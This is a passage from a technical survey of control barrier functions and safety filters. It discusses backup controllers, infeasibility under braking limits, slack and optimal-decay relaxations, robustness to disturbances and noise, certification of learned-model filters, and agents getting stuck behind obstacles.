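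The designer must therefore find a function that accounts for everything the agent may need to do later. The function's safe set must be small enough that, at every state in it, some permitted action keeps the agent inside. If the set is much smaller than the kernel, however, the agent gives up performance without becoming safer. Verifying that a suitable action always exists means checking infinitely many states. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls this verification "notoriously challenging", especially for nonlinear systems with tight limits on their actions.

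### Hand design and polynomial search

For simple systems, the designer can work out by hand how much margin the agent will lose even while acting as safely as it can. In the cruise control example, h keeps falling under full braking until the closing speed w drops to 1.8β. The total loss is (w − 1.8β)²/(2β), or about 12 metres at the speeds above. Subtracting this loss from h gives a valid barrier function, and the car begins to brake that much earlier. Ames, Xu and colleagues derive a more general version for a lead car that may also change speed. In their simulation, a car using this version kept its distance and stayed within its force limits.

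The lane-keeping example follows the same approach. A car must stay within 0.9 metres of the lane's centre, with a sideways acceleration of at most 0.3 times gravity. The barrier function is the distance left before the car drifts past that limit, minus the distance it needs to stop drifting, which is 0.17 metres at a sideways speed of 1 m/s. Both derivations require knowing the best evasive action in advance, and the paper gives no general method for finding such functions.

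If the dynamics are polynomials, a computer can do part of the search for a barrier function. A sum of squares is never negative, so writing an expression such as dh/dt + αh as a sum of squares proves that it is nonnegative at every state. Ames and colleagues explain that the search is difficult because the unknowns multiply each other, so the usual approach is to fix some, solve for the others, then swap.

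### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes the largest possible safe set directly. It assigns to each state the value

V(x) = maximum over policies of the lowest h on the path from x

so V is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best to preserve it. The states with V ≥ 0 form the viability kernel. If the agent follows the best policy, V never falls, because as time passes the minimum covers fewer and fewer moments. Wherever V is smooth, it therefore satisfies the barrier inequality for any α. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) accordingly describes it as a principled source of barrier functions, with the caveat about smoothness. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) builds the permitted rate of decrease into the definition of V, and also allows for bounded disturbances.

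V is hard to compute when there are many state variables, because the standard method calculates it on a grid of states and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. A three-variable grid of 201 × 121 × 201 has 4.9 million points, which is manageable. At the same resolution, ten variables would need more than 10²² points.

### Backup controllers

A backup controller makes it possible to find a safe set without a grid. The designer chooses a simple emergency policy, such as full braking, and a small backup set in which that policy provably keeps the agent safe forever. A state counts as safe if an agent following the emergency policy from that state would reach the backup set within T seconds without breaking the limit on the way. The filter checks this by simulating the emergency policy from the current state, and it permits only actions that keep the agent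 in safe states. The agent does not have to follow the emergency policy, so it can behave much less cautiously than that policy would.

*Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) illustrates the method with an agent that must stay between x = −1 and x = 1 and has the dynamics dx/dt = x³ + u, with u between −0.5 and 0.75. The x³ term pushes the agent outward, and beyond x = 0.794 even the strongest inward action is too weak to stop it. The backup set reaches only to x = 0.22, but simulating the backup policy for four seconds extends the safe set to about x = 0.788, close to the 0.794 limit. A longer simulation would extend it further, but it takes more computation and is more sensitive to model errors.

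The paper's main contribution is a method for designing the backup set and policy, which engineers had mostly designed by intuition and not always verified. The method is to choose a resting point, design a policy that makes the motion around it linear and stable, and keep the backup set small enough that the policy never hits the action limits inside it. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) starts from such a set and uses sum-of-squares proofs to enlarge it.

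### Learned barriers

Learning can replace the grid or the emergency policy. *CN-CBF* (2026) trains a neural network to approximate the reachability value V and uses the network as the barrier function. However, the proof at the start of this section requires the inequality to hold at every state, and a network that fits its training data well may still violate it at other states.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids this problem by learning the emergency policy instead. It verifies only a small backup set around a resting point, where a simple linear controller takes over. Outside this set, a policy trained by reinforcement learning steers the agent to the backup set as quickly as it safely can. Because the filter simulates this policy before relying on it, a badly trained policy makes the safe set smaller but not unsafe, as long as the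 dynamics model is accurate.

In a lane-keeping task with three state variables, Yun and colleagues found that the agent could safely return to the backup set from 33% of states under the learned policy and 23% under a hand-designed one. With a longer simulation, the learned safe set covered 98% of the largest possible safe set, as computed by reachability analysis, on the cross-section they examined. They also tested a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, which had to fly a loop under a 3-metre ceiling. The learned policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%.

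The quadrotor also shows a weakness of high-order CBFs. Thrust appears in a lower-order derivative of the drone's height than rotation does, so the high-order condition contains only thrust, and a filter based on it cannot tilt the drone to avoid the ceiling. Simulating an emergency policy accounts for the effects of both thrust and rotation.

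## When does the hard guarantee fail?

The proof that a control barrier function keeps the agent safe assumes that some permitted action always satisfies the barrier inequality. It also assumes that the model of the dynamics is exact, that the filter corrects the action at every instant, and that no random force acts on the state. Real machines violate each assumption to some degree, and each violation requires a different fix.

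### When no permitted action is enough

Suppose a car drives toward a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop. The designer uses the distance D to the wall as the safety function and applies a high-order barrier with both rates equal to 1. The filter then requires the car to brake at a rate of at least 2v − D, where v is its speed.

At 20 m/s this requirement is zero until the car is 40 metres from the wall. The filter lets the car hold its speed up to the last point at which full braking would stop it in time, and then requires only gentle braking. If the brakes could deliver any rate the filter required, the required rate t seconds later would be 20te^(−t) m/s², which peaks at 20/e ≈ 7.4 m/s² after one second.

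The required braking exceeds 5 m/s² after 0.36 seconds, and from then on the quadratic program has no solution. At that point the car is 33 metres from the wall, travelling at 19 m/s, and needs 36 metres to stop. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 5.6 m/s. The car met both starting conditions of the high-order barrier, so the designer had no advance warning.

Lower rates make the filter act earlier. With both rates at 0.5, the car starts braking 80 metres from the wall and the required braking peaks at 3.7 m/s². But the peak grows in proportion to the initial speed, so at 30 m/s the same filter would require 5.5 m/s² and fail again. The earlier safety function, D − v²/10, works at every speed, but such functions are hard to find for complicated machines.

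*Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) proposes a third repair, which treats the compatibility of the barrier condition and the action limits as another safety constraint. The car's brakes can meet the demand as long as 5 − (2v − D) is at least zero, so the designer can use this expression as a second safety function. With a barrier rate of 1, the added constraint makes the car start braking at 55 metres, and the demand peaks at exactly 5 m/s².

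At 30 m/s, however, the added constraint would require 7.5 m/s², so it would need its own feasibility constraint. The paper acknowledges that adding constraints this way may never end. It therefore looks for feasibility constraints similar in form to the original barrier condition, which avoids the conflict.

### What a slack variable gives up

Engineers usually want a program that always returns some action. They can ensure this by weakening the safety condition to dh/dt ≥ −αh − ξ, where ξ ≥ 0 is a slack variable penalized in the objective. The cruise controller in the previous section had slack only in its goal. Adding slack to the safety condition as well turns the hard constraint into a soft one.

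How much safety this sacrifices depends on how the filter's objective penalizes violations. If the designer of the recurring example adds ½λξ² to the objective, the agent comes to rest at x = 1 + 1/(1 + λα). For λ = 9 and α = 5 that is 1.02, although an action that satisfies the original condition is always available. As with the quadratic penalty, a small violation adds almost nothing to the objective.

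A linear penalty λξ avoids this. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) prove in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* that this penalty makes the slack zero whenever the program has a solution without slack, as long as λ exceeds the largest multiplier of the hard constraints. In the recurring example, the multiplier never exceeds 1 inside the safe set, so any λ above 1 keeps the agent at or below x = 1.

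When no permitted action meets the safety condition, a program with slack picks the action that comes closest to meeting it at that instant. The car in the braking example brakes fully after 0.36 seconds and still hits the wall at 5.6 m/s. Kushwaha and Biron therefore state their filter's guarantee only for steps on which the slack is zero. A designer who uses slack should record how often it is positive, because the solver returns an answer even when the safety condition is not met.

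### Letting the filter choose its own rate

An optimal-decay barrier relaxes the condition in a different way. The program chooses a factor ω along with the action, and the condition becomes:

dh/dt ≥ −ωαh

The objective includes a penalty p(ω − 1)², which keeps ω near its normal value of 1. Whenever h is positive, a large enough ω makes the right-hand side as negative as needed. *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this to prove that the program has a solution at every state strictly inside the safe set, even when actions are limited.

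The method was tested on cruise control, with the same following distance and braking limit as in the previous section. The car started 100 metres behind another travelling at 16 m/s. The ordinary program became infeasible when the car started at 30 or 32 m/s. The optimal-decay version always had a solution, and with p = 10⁸ it kept the car safe.

With p = 100, however, the car that started at 32 m/s left the safe set after about 4 seconds. It could have stayed inside, since by the braking formula from the previous section, full braking from the beginning would have used about 27 of the 42 metres of margin. Because p was low, relaxing the condition incurred a smaller penalty than braking.

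Zeng and colleagues explain that having a solution now does not ensure having one later. At h = 0, ω multiplies zero, so changing it no longer loosens the constraint. In the wall example, with a large p and a free ω on the second barrier condition, the program has solutions for another 1.3 seconds. The car is then 12.5 metres from the wall at 12.5 m/s, and it needs 15.6 metres to stop. It has been braking fully since the ordinary program failed, so it hits the wall at the same speed as it did with that program.

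Optimal decay is more useful when actions are unlimited but sometimes have no immediate effect on safety. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that sets its acceleration and must stay between x = −1 and x = 1, with 1 − x² as the safety function. This function is flat at x = 0, so the action drops out of the high-order condition there. With both barrier rates at 2, the condition fails if the agent passes x = 0 faster than about 1.41.

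The ordinary filter's command grows without bound in the middle of the safe range. If the agent passes x = 0 at a speed of 1.5, the optimal-decay filter can satisfy the condition by raising ω to 1.125. Ong and colleagues prove that this filter makes the safe set forward invariant in such systems. The designer has to check only the states where the barrier function is zero and the action cannot influence it.

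This proof assumes unlimited actions, so it does not apply to the car. The bound h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt) is also no longer guaranteed. Because ω can take any value, the condition is equivalent to Nagumo's condition at the boundary, and only the penalty on ω discourages the agent from approaching the limit quickly.

### Forces that the model leaves out

Suppose now that the agent in the recurring example can take any action, but the model omits a steady push of 0.5, so the true dynamics are dx/dt = u + 0.5. With α = 5, the filter commands u = 5(1 − x) near the limit, and the agent comes to rest where this command cancels the push, at x = 1.1. The filter finds a solution at every instant and its calculations are correct for the model, but the agent stays beyond the limit of x = 1.

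The size of the violation is predictable. If the disturbance can lower dh/dt by at most d, the agent satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh − d. Multiplying by e^(αt), as in the ideal case, gives:

d/dt [(h + d/α)·e^(αt)] ≥ 0

So h + d/α stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. The filter makes a larger set forward invariant, namely all states with h ≥ −d/α. In the example this set is x ≤ 1.1, and the agent comes to rest at its boundary, x = 1.1.

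*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) turned this observation into a general definition. A system is input-to-state safe if it stays in a set that grows with the largest disturbance and shrinks back to the original safe set as the disturbance vanishes. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the enlarged set as all states with h + γ(d) ≥ 0, where γ is zero at d = 0 and increases with d. In the recurring example, γ(d) = d/α. The constraint is still hard, but its limit depends on the disturbance.

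The designer can control the enlargement by adding a term to the barrier condition. Let b again be the effect of the action on dh/dt, and let the filter require:

dh/dt ≥ −αh + |b|²/ε

A disturbance of size d that enters through the action lowers dh/dt by at most |b|d. Completing the square shows that |b|d is at most |b|²/ε + εd²/4, so the added term |b|²/ε offsets all but εd²/4 of the disturbance's effect. The agent then stays where h ≥ −εd²/(4α). The designer can choose ε without knowing d, and a larger disturbance than expected still causes only a bounded violation.

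With α = 5 and ε = 1, the agent rests at x = 0.9 under the push of 0.5 and at x = 0.8 without it, so the protection reduces the space the agent can use. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) makes this loss smaller by letting the added term vary with h. The term can then be large near the limit and small well inside the safe set, where the agent has room to recover from a disturbance.

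If the designer knows the largest possible disturbance, a robust margin can remove the violation completely. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) tightens the condition by the disturbance bound times the steepest slope of h. In the example, both the margin and the bound are 0.5. The agent rests at x = 1 under the largest disturbance and at x = 0.9 with no disturbance.

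Garg and colleagues treat sensor error similarly, by shrinking the safe set. If the agent's estimate of its position may be wrong by 0.05, it has to keep that estimate at or below 0.95. The guarantee then depends on the two bounds, and a push of 0.8 would still take the agent over the limit.

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a filter tested on a full-size automated truck. When the vehicle ahead braked hard, the filter kept the truck at a safe distance in simulation but not on the road, because the model left out the complicated behaviour of the truck's brakes. The researchers measured the resulting disturbances and made the filter robust to them. The truck then met its safety requirement both in simulation and in the experiment.

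### Acting in steps

Since the violation under a disturbance is d/α, a larger α may look like a free improvement. But a digital filter holds each action for a time step Δt, and this puts an upper limit on α. Near the boundary in the recurring example, the filter sets u = αh, so one step changes the safety function to:

h_next = (1 − αΔt)·h

With α = 15 and a step of 0.1 seconds, each step multiplies h by −0.5. An agent at h = 0.07 moves at a speed of 1.05 and ends the step at h = −0.035. It then moves to 0.0175 and −0.00875, crossing the limit repeatedly as it settles. Every command satisfied the barrier inequality when the filter calculated it, but a command could become unsafe before the step ended.

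Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove a general bound for agents that set their own velocity. After k steps:

h_k ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k·h₀ − μ/(αΔt)

The bound holds only if the agent stays in some bounded region and 0 ≤ 1 − αΔt < 1, which rules out α = 15 with a step of 0.1. Here μ is the largest single-step error, over that region, from treating h as a straight line.

In the recurring example, h is a straight line, so μ is zero and any α up to 10 is safe with this step. If the designer uses h = 1 − x² instead, the error in one step is u²Δt². For an agent that starts between x = 0 and x = 1, with speeds up to 2 and α = 5, the second term of the bound is 0.08 for a step of 0.1 seconds and 0.008 for a step of 0.01 seconds. This is a worst case, and the agent may never violate its limit. The term approaches zero as the step shrinks. Yang and colleagues consider steps of at most 0.01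 seconds small enough to use continuous-time filters directly when training in a simulator.

The bound applies only at the instants when the filter acts. An agent that moves in a straight line during each step can be outside a round obstacle at the start and end of the step but still cut through its edge in between. A separate margin has to cover this.

Another repair is to predict the state at the end of the step and require h_next ≥ ρh, with ρ between 0 and 1. This condition accounts for the step length, but if the prediction depends on the action in a complicated way, the filter is no longer a quadratic program.

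The assumptions also interact. In the recurring example, the upper bound on α is 10 with a step of 0.1 seconds. Under the unmodelled push of 0.5, the agent then rests at least 0.05 beyond the limit, unless the designer adds a robust margin or shortens the step. For a machine with limited brakes, even α = 10 may be far too high, since the car crashed at a rate of 1.

### What survives random noise

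A robust margin needs a bound on the disturbance. Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random noise, has none, because its random displacement over any interval follows a normal distribution. For a system with such noise, the natural barrier condition requires the average rate of change of h to be at least −αh. (If h is curved, the average includes an extra term for the noise.)

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, wrongly claimed that this condition keeps the agent safe forever with probability 1. Researchers applied the result widely, and it had more than 50 citations according to *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions for Economics* (2023). Clark and two co-authors later refuted it in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023). Their counterexample is a particle that only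 moves at random, has no controls and must keep x ≥ 0.

With h = x, the average rate of change of h is zero, which is never below −h inside the safe set. The condition therefore holds, but the particle can still leave the safe set. If it starts at x = 1 and the noise has unit strength, it leaves within one second with probability 32% and within 100 seconds with probability 92%.

The original proof divided time into alternating periods when h was above or below a chosen level, and extended the bound from each period to the next. This works only if the periods eventually cover all of time. Once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses it infinitely often within any later interval, however short, that starts at that moment. Extending the bound one period at a time therefore never gets past that moment.

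The hard guarantee also fails for an agent with a filter when noise is present. Suppose noise of strength 0.1 acts on the recurring agent, with α = 5. Near the limit, the filter's command pulls h toward zero from both sides, while the noise moves it randomly. In the long run, the agent spends about half its time beyond the limit x = 1, and during that time it exceeds the limit by 0.025 on average.

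So and colleagues also give a condition that does guarantee safety with probability 1. It uses a barrier B that grows to infinity at the limit, such as 1/h, and restricts how fast B may grow on average. They use a different proof to show that B then stays finite at all times, so the agent never reaches the limit. In terms of h, with noise of strength σ, the condition requires an inward push that grows like σ²/h as h shrinks.

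For σ = 0.1, the required speed σ²/h is about 1 at h = 0.01 and about 10 at h = 0.001. No real motor can keep increasing its speed this way as h shrinks. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems and Safety-critical Control Designs* (2022) gives a looser condition, under which B may grow in proportion to its own size, but with B = 1/h the σ²/h term remains.

Unlimited force alone doesn't guarantee safety either. When the noise has constant strength, So and colleagues prove that a push proportional to 1/√h still lets the agent reach the limit with positive probability, even though the push becomes infinite there. A push of at least σ²/(2h) is enough to keep the agent from reaching the limit.

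Machines with limited actions can still have a guarantee over a finite time. Suppose h never exceeds some maximum M. Under Clark's condition, the average of h·e^(αt) does not fall before the agent crosses the limit. At time T, counting paths that have crossed as zero, this quantity is at most M·e^(αT) on the others. The probability of staying safe until T is therefore at least:

(h(0)/M)·e^(−αT)

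With noise, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for an agent that starts at h = M is 90% over ten seconds with α = 0.01, but less than 1% over one second with α = 5. A larger α weakens the guarantee when there is noise, whereas without noise α affects only how the agent approaches the limit.

### Margins for a learned model

A filter for a learning agent often has to use a model learned from data, and the model's errors are neither bounded in advance nor purely random. Kushwaha and Biron studied filters built on Koopman models, which add features to the state so that nonlinear dynamics become approximately linear. To allow for prediction errors, the designer tests the model on data not used to fit it and sets the margin to cover 95% of the errors.

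However, the data come from one policy, and the filter has to protect a different one. On new episodes from the original policy, the margins covered 94 to 96% of errors, as intended. On policies trained with reinforcement learning, coverage fell to as little as 3% for simulated quadrotors and 0.2% for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit. Coverage tended to be lower when a policy's actions differed more from those in the data.

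Kushwaha and Biron traced the problem to their data collection. They had run a trained policy with very little random variation in its actions, so the state almost completely determined each action. In one case, only about 3% of the variation in the actions was independent of the state. The model therefore did not separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state that prompted it. For one quadrotor, its estimates of the four motors' effects on vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, and the last error meant that the model had that motor pushing in the wrong direction. The model still predicted well for the policy that had produced the data.

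Adding much stronger random variation to the actions during data collection fixed most of this. The table shows the percentage of errors within the margin for the median and worst trained policies.

| Task | Weak variation: median | Worst | Strong variation: median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in 2D, hovering | 72% | 3% | 96% | 18% |
| Quadrotor in 2D, following a path | 54% | 18% | 88% | 39% |
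| Quadrotor in 3D, hovering | 80% | 10% | 96% | 85% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, following a path | 31% | 15% | 93% | 78% |
| Walker | 23% | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | 0% | 53% | 2% |

Recalculating the margins on the new policy's data, without improving the model, restored coverage but made the margins 5 to 13 times larger. For one quadrotor, the margin on altitude then exceeded the largest correction its rotors could make in one step. On the two legged robots, where the model stayed poor, the researchers adapted the margin continually during training. With a fixed margin, the share of steps over the speed limit rose from 2.4% to 31.9% on Walker and from 0% to 72.3% on HalfCheetah.

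Even 95% coverage guarantees little over a whole episode, since it allows five uncovered errors in every hundred steps. These errors matter more when the agent operates close to its limits. The quadrotors were near a limit on at most 3% of steps, while HalfCheetah was near its speed limit on 99%.

Kushwaha and Biron therefore certify the finished policy and filter together, without relying on the model. They fix a sequence of margins in advance, from large to small, and test each in turn on 300 new episodes. A margin passes if at most 8 episodes are unsafe. They stop at the first margin that fails and use the last one that passed. The procedure has at most a 5% chance of approving a policy that is unsafe in more than 5% of episodes.

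Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 were certified, and none of these was unsafe in more than 4% of further test episodes. For the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, the largest margin made the constraints incompatible, so certification needed a second sequence. On the quadrotors, most of the certified policies needed no margin. On Walker, certification reduced unsafe episodes from 80% to 0.1% but cut the average return from 2,546 to 318, largely because the robot moved slowly. The certificate applies only to a fixed policy in the conditions of the test, so it does not cover training.

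The study also shows how easily an evaluation can overstate safety. It replaces an earlier version that reported no violations on the pole-balancing task. After correcting the evaluation, the researchers found that one of the earlier agents violated its constraints on about 14% of steps.

A more accurate model cannot make up for actions that are too limited to keep the system safe. When Kushwaha and Biron made the 3D quadrotor 5% heavier, it fell below its altitude floor in every episode under the original margin. Its thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half the available correction. Replacing the learned model with a physical one did not help, even though the physical model's errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller under normal conditions.

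In another task, a robot in a corridor had to turn before it could push itself away from a wall. The filter looked only one step ahead, so it could not plan this manoeuvre. The filter needed slack on 10.6% of steps, and 26% of episodes were unsafe for policies trained with one of the two learning algorithms. Larger margins only increased the slack, and none of these policies received a certificate.

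## How do the two kinds of constraint compare in the behaviour they produce?

If an agent reacts only to its current position, strict versions of the two constraints give it almost the same path. In the recurring example, the agent follows the nominal command u = 2 − x until it reaches x = 1 after 0.69 seconds, and then stays there. In this kind of motion, called projected dynamics, the agent follows its nominal policy inside the safe set and loses only the outward part of its velocity at the boundary.

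The table gives the largest distance between this projected path and the agent's actual path, for a start at x = 0.

| α or λ | Safety filter with barrier rate α | Quadratic penalty with weight λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

The filtered agent lags behind the projected path and stays inside the limit, while the penalised agent goes past it. In both cases the distance shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the setting. A kinked penalty with any weight above 1 reproduces the projected path exactly.

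### Two convergence theorems

*Continuous Approximations of Projected Dynamical Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (Delimpaltadakis, Cortés and Heemels, 2024) proves the general result for filters. The agent can set its own velocity, and the filter picks the permitted velocity nearest to the nominal one. As α goes to infinity, the filtered path converges uniformly to the projected path over any finite period.

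The theorem assumes that the safe set is closed and bounded and that the nominal velocity changes smoothly enough. The slope of the safety function h must also change smoothly and not be zero at the boundary, and h can be small only near the boundary. Requiring a bounded set is a mild restriction, because the set can be as large as the designer likes. The theorem also assumes full control over the velocity, which is a stronger requirement and excludes a car with limited brakes.

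The proof starts from where the filter acts. If the nominal policy lowers h at a rate of at most R, the filter acts only where h is below R/α, and this layer gets thinner as α grows. Inside the layer, the filtered velocity is close to one that the projected dynamics would allow at a nearby point. For large enough α, the mismatch in position and in velocity is at most:

σ(α) = max{1, L + CR}·γ(R/α)

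Here γ converts a value of h into a distance from the boundary, L measures how quickly the nominal velocity varies, and C depends on how sharply h curves. In the recurring example between x = 0 and x = 1, this gives σ = 2/α. The bound applies to the dynamics, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence for the paths. In a simulation of a power inverter that imitates a generator, the paths for α = 100 and α = 300 were almost indistinguishable from the projected path.

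The matching result for penalties comes from anti-windup control. Many controllers accumulate past errors into a command. When a valve is already fully open, the accumulated command can keep growing even though the valve cannot follow it, and the controller then takes a long time to recover. Anti-windup pulls the command x back toward P(x), the nearest value that the hardware can deliver:

dx/dt = f(x) − (x − P(x))/K

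where f is the nominal rate of change. In the recurring example, x − P(x) is simply the excess over 1, so this is the quadratic penalty with λ = 1/K.

Hauswirth, Dörfler and Teel (2020) prove in *Anti-Windup Approximations of Oblique Projected Dynamics for Feedback-Based Optimization* that the path stays within KM of the safe set if the nominal speed is at most M and K is small enough. As K goes to zero, the path converges uniformly to the projected path over any finite period. For λ = 99 and a start at x = 0, where the nominal speed is 2, the bound is 0.020 and the actual overshoot is 0.010.

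This theorem requires f to be Lipschitz everywhere and the safe set to be prox-regular, meaning that every point close enough to the set has a single nearest point in it. The safe set around a round obstacle is prox-regular, but the safe set around some obstacles with sharp tips is not. Just inside such a tip, two safe points are equally near, and the pushes toward them partly cancel. Hauswirth and colleagues show that the agent can then go deeper into the obstacle than KM, however small K is.

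Anti-windup has a practical advantage where the hardware enforces the limit, because the controller does not need the limit's value. It can also remove the bias that a quadratic penalty leaves. Suppose the recurring agent's x is a command to a valve that cannot go beyond 1, and the controller computes the nominal rate from the valve's actual position, as 2 − P(x). The command then settles at 1 + K and the valve at exactly 1, for any K below 4. A filter requires h, but it keeps x itself inside the limit.

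### Acting early

An agent that plans ahead would slow down from the start and reach x = 1 at zero speed, which is a better safe path than the projected one.

The difference in cost is small here. Measured by the planning agent's excess cost, the best safe path has a cost of 1.07. The cost is 4% higher for a filter with α = 5, 6% higher for one with α = 20, and 7% higher for projected dynamics. Looking only at the present moment does little harm to an agent that can stop instantly, but much more to one that cannot, such as the car that hit the wall in the previous section.

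Cohen and Belta, in *Approximate Optimal Control for Safety-Critical Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, call filters myopic for this reason. They also object that adding slack to keep the quadratic program solvable can stop the agent from reaching its target. Their alternative puts the barrier inside a long-horizon objective. With the target at x = 0, the agent minimises the integral over all future time of:

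xᵀQx + (cost of the action) + s(x)/h(x)

The first term grows with the distance from the target. The last term grows without bound at the limit. The designer chooses the factor s(x), between 0 and 1, so that this term matters only near the boundary.

If the lowest achievable total cost, V(x), is finite and smooth throughout the interior of the safe set, the optimal policy reaches the target, respects the limits on the action and never leaves the safe set. The agent cannot reach the boundary because V falls along its path but is infinite at the boundary. V is infinite there because an agent with limited actions can change h only at a limited rate, so it would accumulate an infinite cost. If the safe set is also closed and bounded, the optimal action satisfies the barrier inequality for some class-K function.

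Much of the difficulty lies in the assumption about V. If the safe set contains states from which the agent cannot avoid leaving it, V is infinite at those states, so the assumption requires the safe set to lie within the viability kernel. V also solves a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation that usually has no closed-form solution. Cohen and Belta therefore learn V while the agent runs, with an actor and a critic. They use a model of the dynamics to evaluate the error in the equation at points around the current state, so the agent does not have to take exploratory actions that might be dangerous.

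### Getting stuck behind an obstacle

Suppose an agent moving in a plane sets its velocity directly and heads for the origin with the command u = −position. It starts at (4, 0), and a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 0) blocks the straight path. The shortest route around the disc is 4.51 long, only 13% longer than the straight line.

A filtered agent comes to rest at (3, 0) instead of taking this route, whatever the value of α. The nominal command points straight at the centre of the disc and the filter's correction acts in the opposite direction, so the filter can slow the agent but not turn it.

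Suppose the designer instead uses the quadratic penalty ½λd², where d is the depth inside the disc. The penalty pushes the agent back with strength λd. If λ is above 2, the agent gets stuck inside the disc, in violation of the constraint, at the point where λ(3 − x) = x, which gives x = 3λ/(1 + λ). That is 2.7 for λ = 9 and 2.97 for λ = 99. If λ is below 2, the push is too weak to stop the agent before the centre. Beyond the centre, the penalty pushes it out of the far side, and it reaches its goal at the origin after passing through the obstacle.

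Robotics engineers met this problem with potential fields, long before barrier functions. A potential field is a function that is low at the goal and high at obstacles, and the robot is steered down its slope. Matias and Silvestre (2025) note in *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* that potential fields trap the robot in much the same way.

### When the trap attracts

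The resting point at (3, 0) is unstable. If the agent touches the disc at an angle θ from the line through the disc's centre, it slides along the edge away from (3, 0) at speed 2 sin θ. An agent that arrives 0.01 radians off the line clears the disc after about 2.9 seconds. Only agents that start exactly on the line behind the disc stay stuck, although others are delayed.

Other goals and obstacles produce resting points that attract. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, study the program that combines a soft goal condition with a hard safety condition. Let V be the control Lyapunov function in that program, or goal function for short. At a resting point on the boundary, the slopes of V and h line up, so that ∇V = c∇h for some c ≥ 0. For an agent that sets its own velocity, the point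 is stable if

H_V − cH_h

is positive in every direction, where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives. In other words, the contours of the goal function must curve more tightly than the obstacle.

In the disc example, V = ½|x|² and h = ½(|x − centre|² − 1), where x is now the position in the plane. At (3, 0), c is 3 and the difference is 1 − 3 = −2 in every direction, so the test fails, as it should for an unstable point.

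Reis and colleagues simulated an agent with V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²) and a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). This goal function pulls the agent toward the vertical axis much more strongly than down it, which leads the agent to the point directly above the disc, (0, 4.5). Even an agent that started at (4, 4) failed to reach the origin. With c again equal to 3, the difference is 6 − 3 = 3 along the edge and 1 − 3 = −2 across it, so the example does not strictly pass the test. But the barrier condition already controls motion across the edge, so the comparison along the edge determines whether the agent gets stuck.

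A flat wall has no curvature, so H_h is zero and every goal function that curves upward in all directions produces a stable resting point. The recurring example also has a stable resting point, at x = 1, where the designer wants the agent to stop. The filter does not distinguish between a target that is out of reach and one that can be reached by going around an obstacle.

Agents can also get stuck far from any obstacle if the goal condition has slack. Suppose the dynamics are dx/dt = x + u, so the agent drifts away from its target at x = 0, and the program minimises ½u² + ½pδ² subject to dV/dt ≤ −V + δ, with V = ½x². The agent settles at a distance of √(2/p) from the target, which is 1 for p = 2 and 0.1 for p = 200. The cause is the same as with a quadratic penalty. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) locates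 such points for general systems. Its modified program removes all the unwanted resting points inside the safe set and one type on the boundary, and makes the target locally stable.

### Repairs and their limit

No continuous policy can bring the agent to its target from every safe state around a bounded obstacle. The agent has to pass on the left from some starting states and on the right from others, so under a continuous policy there must be states in between from which it passes on neither side. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when an obstacle leaves a hole in the safe set, the best possible outcome is a single unstable resting point. The filter in the disc example already achieves this.

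The same limit applies to planning. The smooth V that Cohen and Belta assume cannot exist around the disc, because it would yield a continuous policy that succeeds from every safe state, and no such policy exists. The true V has a crease along the line behind the disc, where passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good. A planner can still choose a side there, but its policy is then discontinuous at the crease.

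One family of repairs tries to leave only unstable resting points. Which action is "nearest" depends on how the filter weighs corrections in different directions, and *On the relationship between control barrier functions and projected dynamical systems* (Delimpaltadakis and Heemels, 2023) shows that this weighting can determine whether the agent reaches its target. The paper considers nominal policies under which any two paths draw steadily closer together, as measured by some matrix G. The agent still reaches its target if the safe set is convex, the filter uses the same G to measure its corrections, and α is large enough. In the paper's simulation with α = 1, the agent reached the target when the filter used the right matrix, but a wrong one created a stable resting point on the boundary. The safe set around a disc is not convex, so this result does not cover the disc example.

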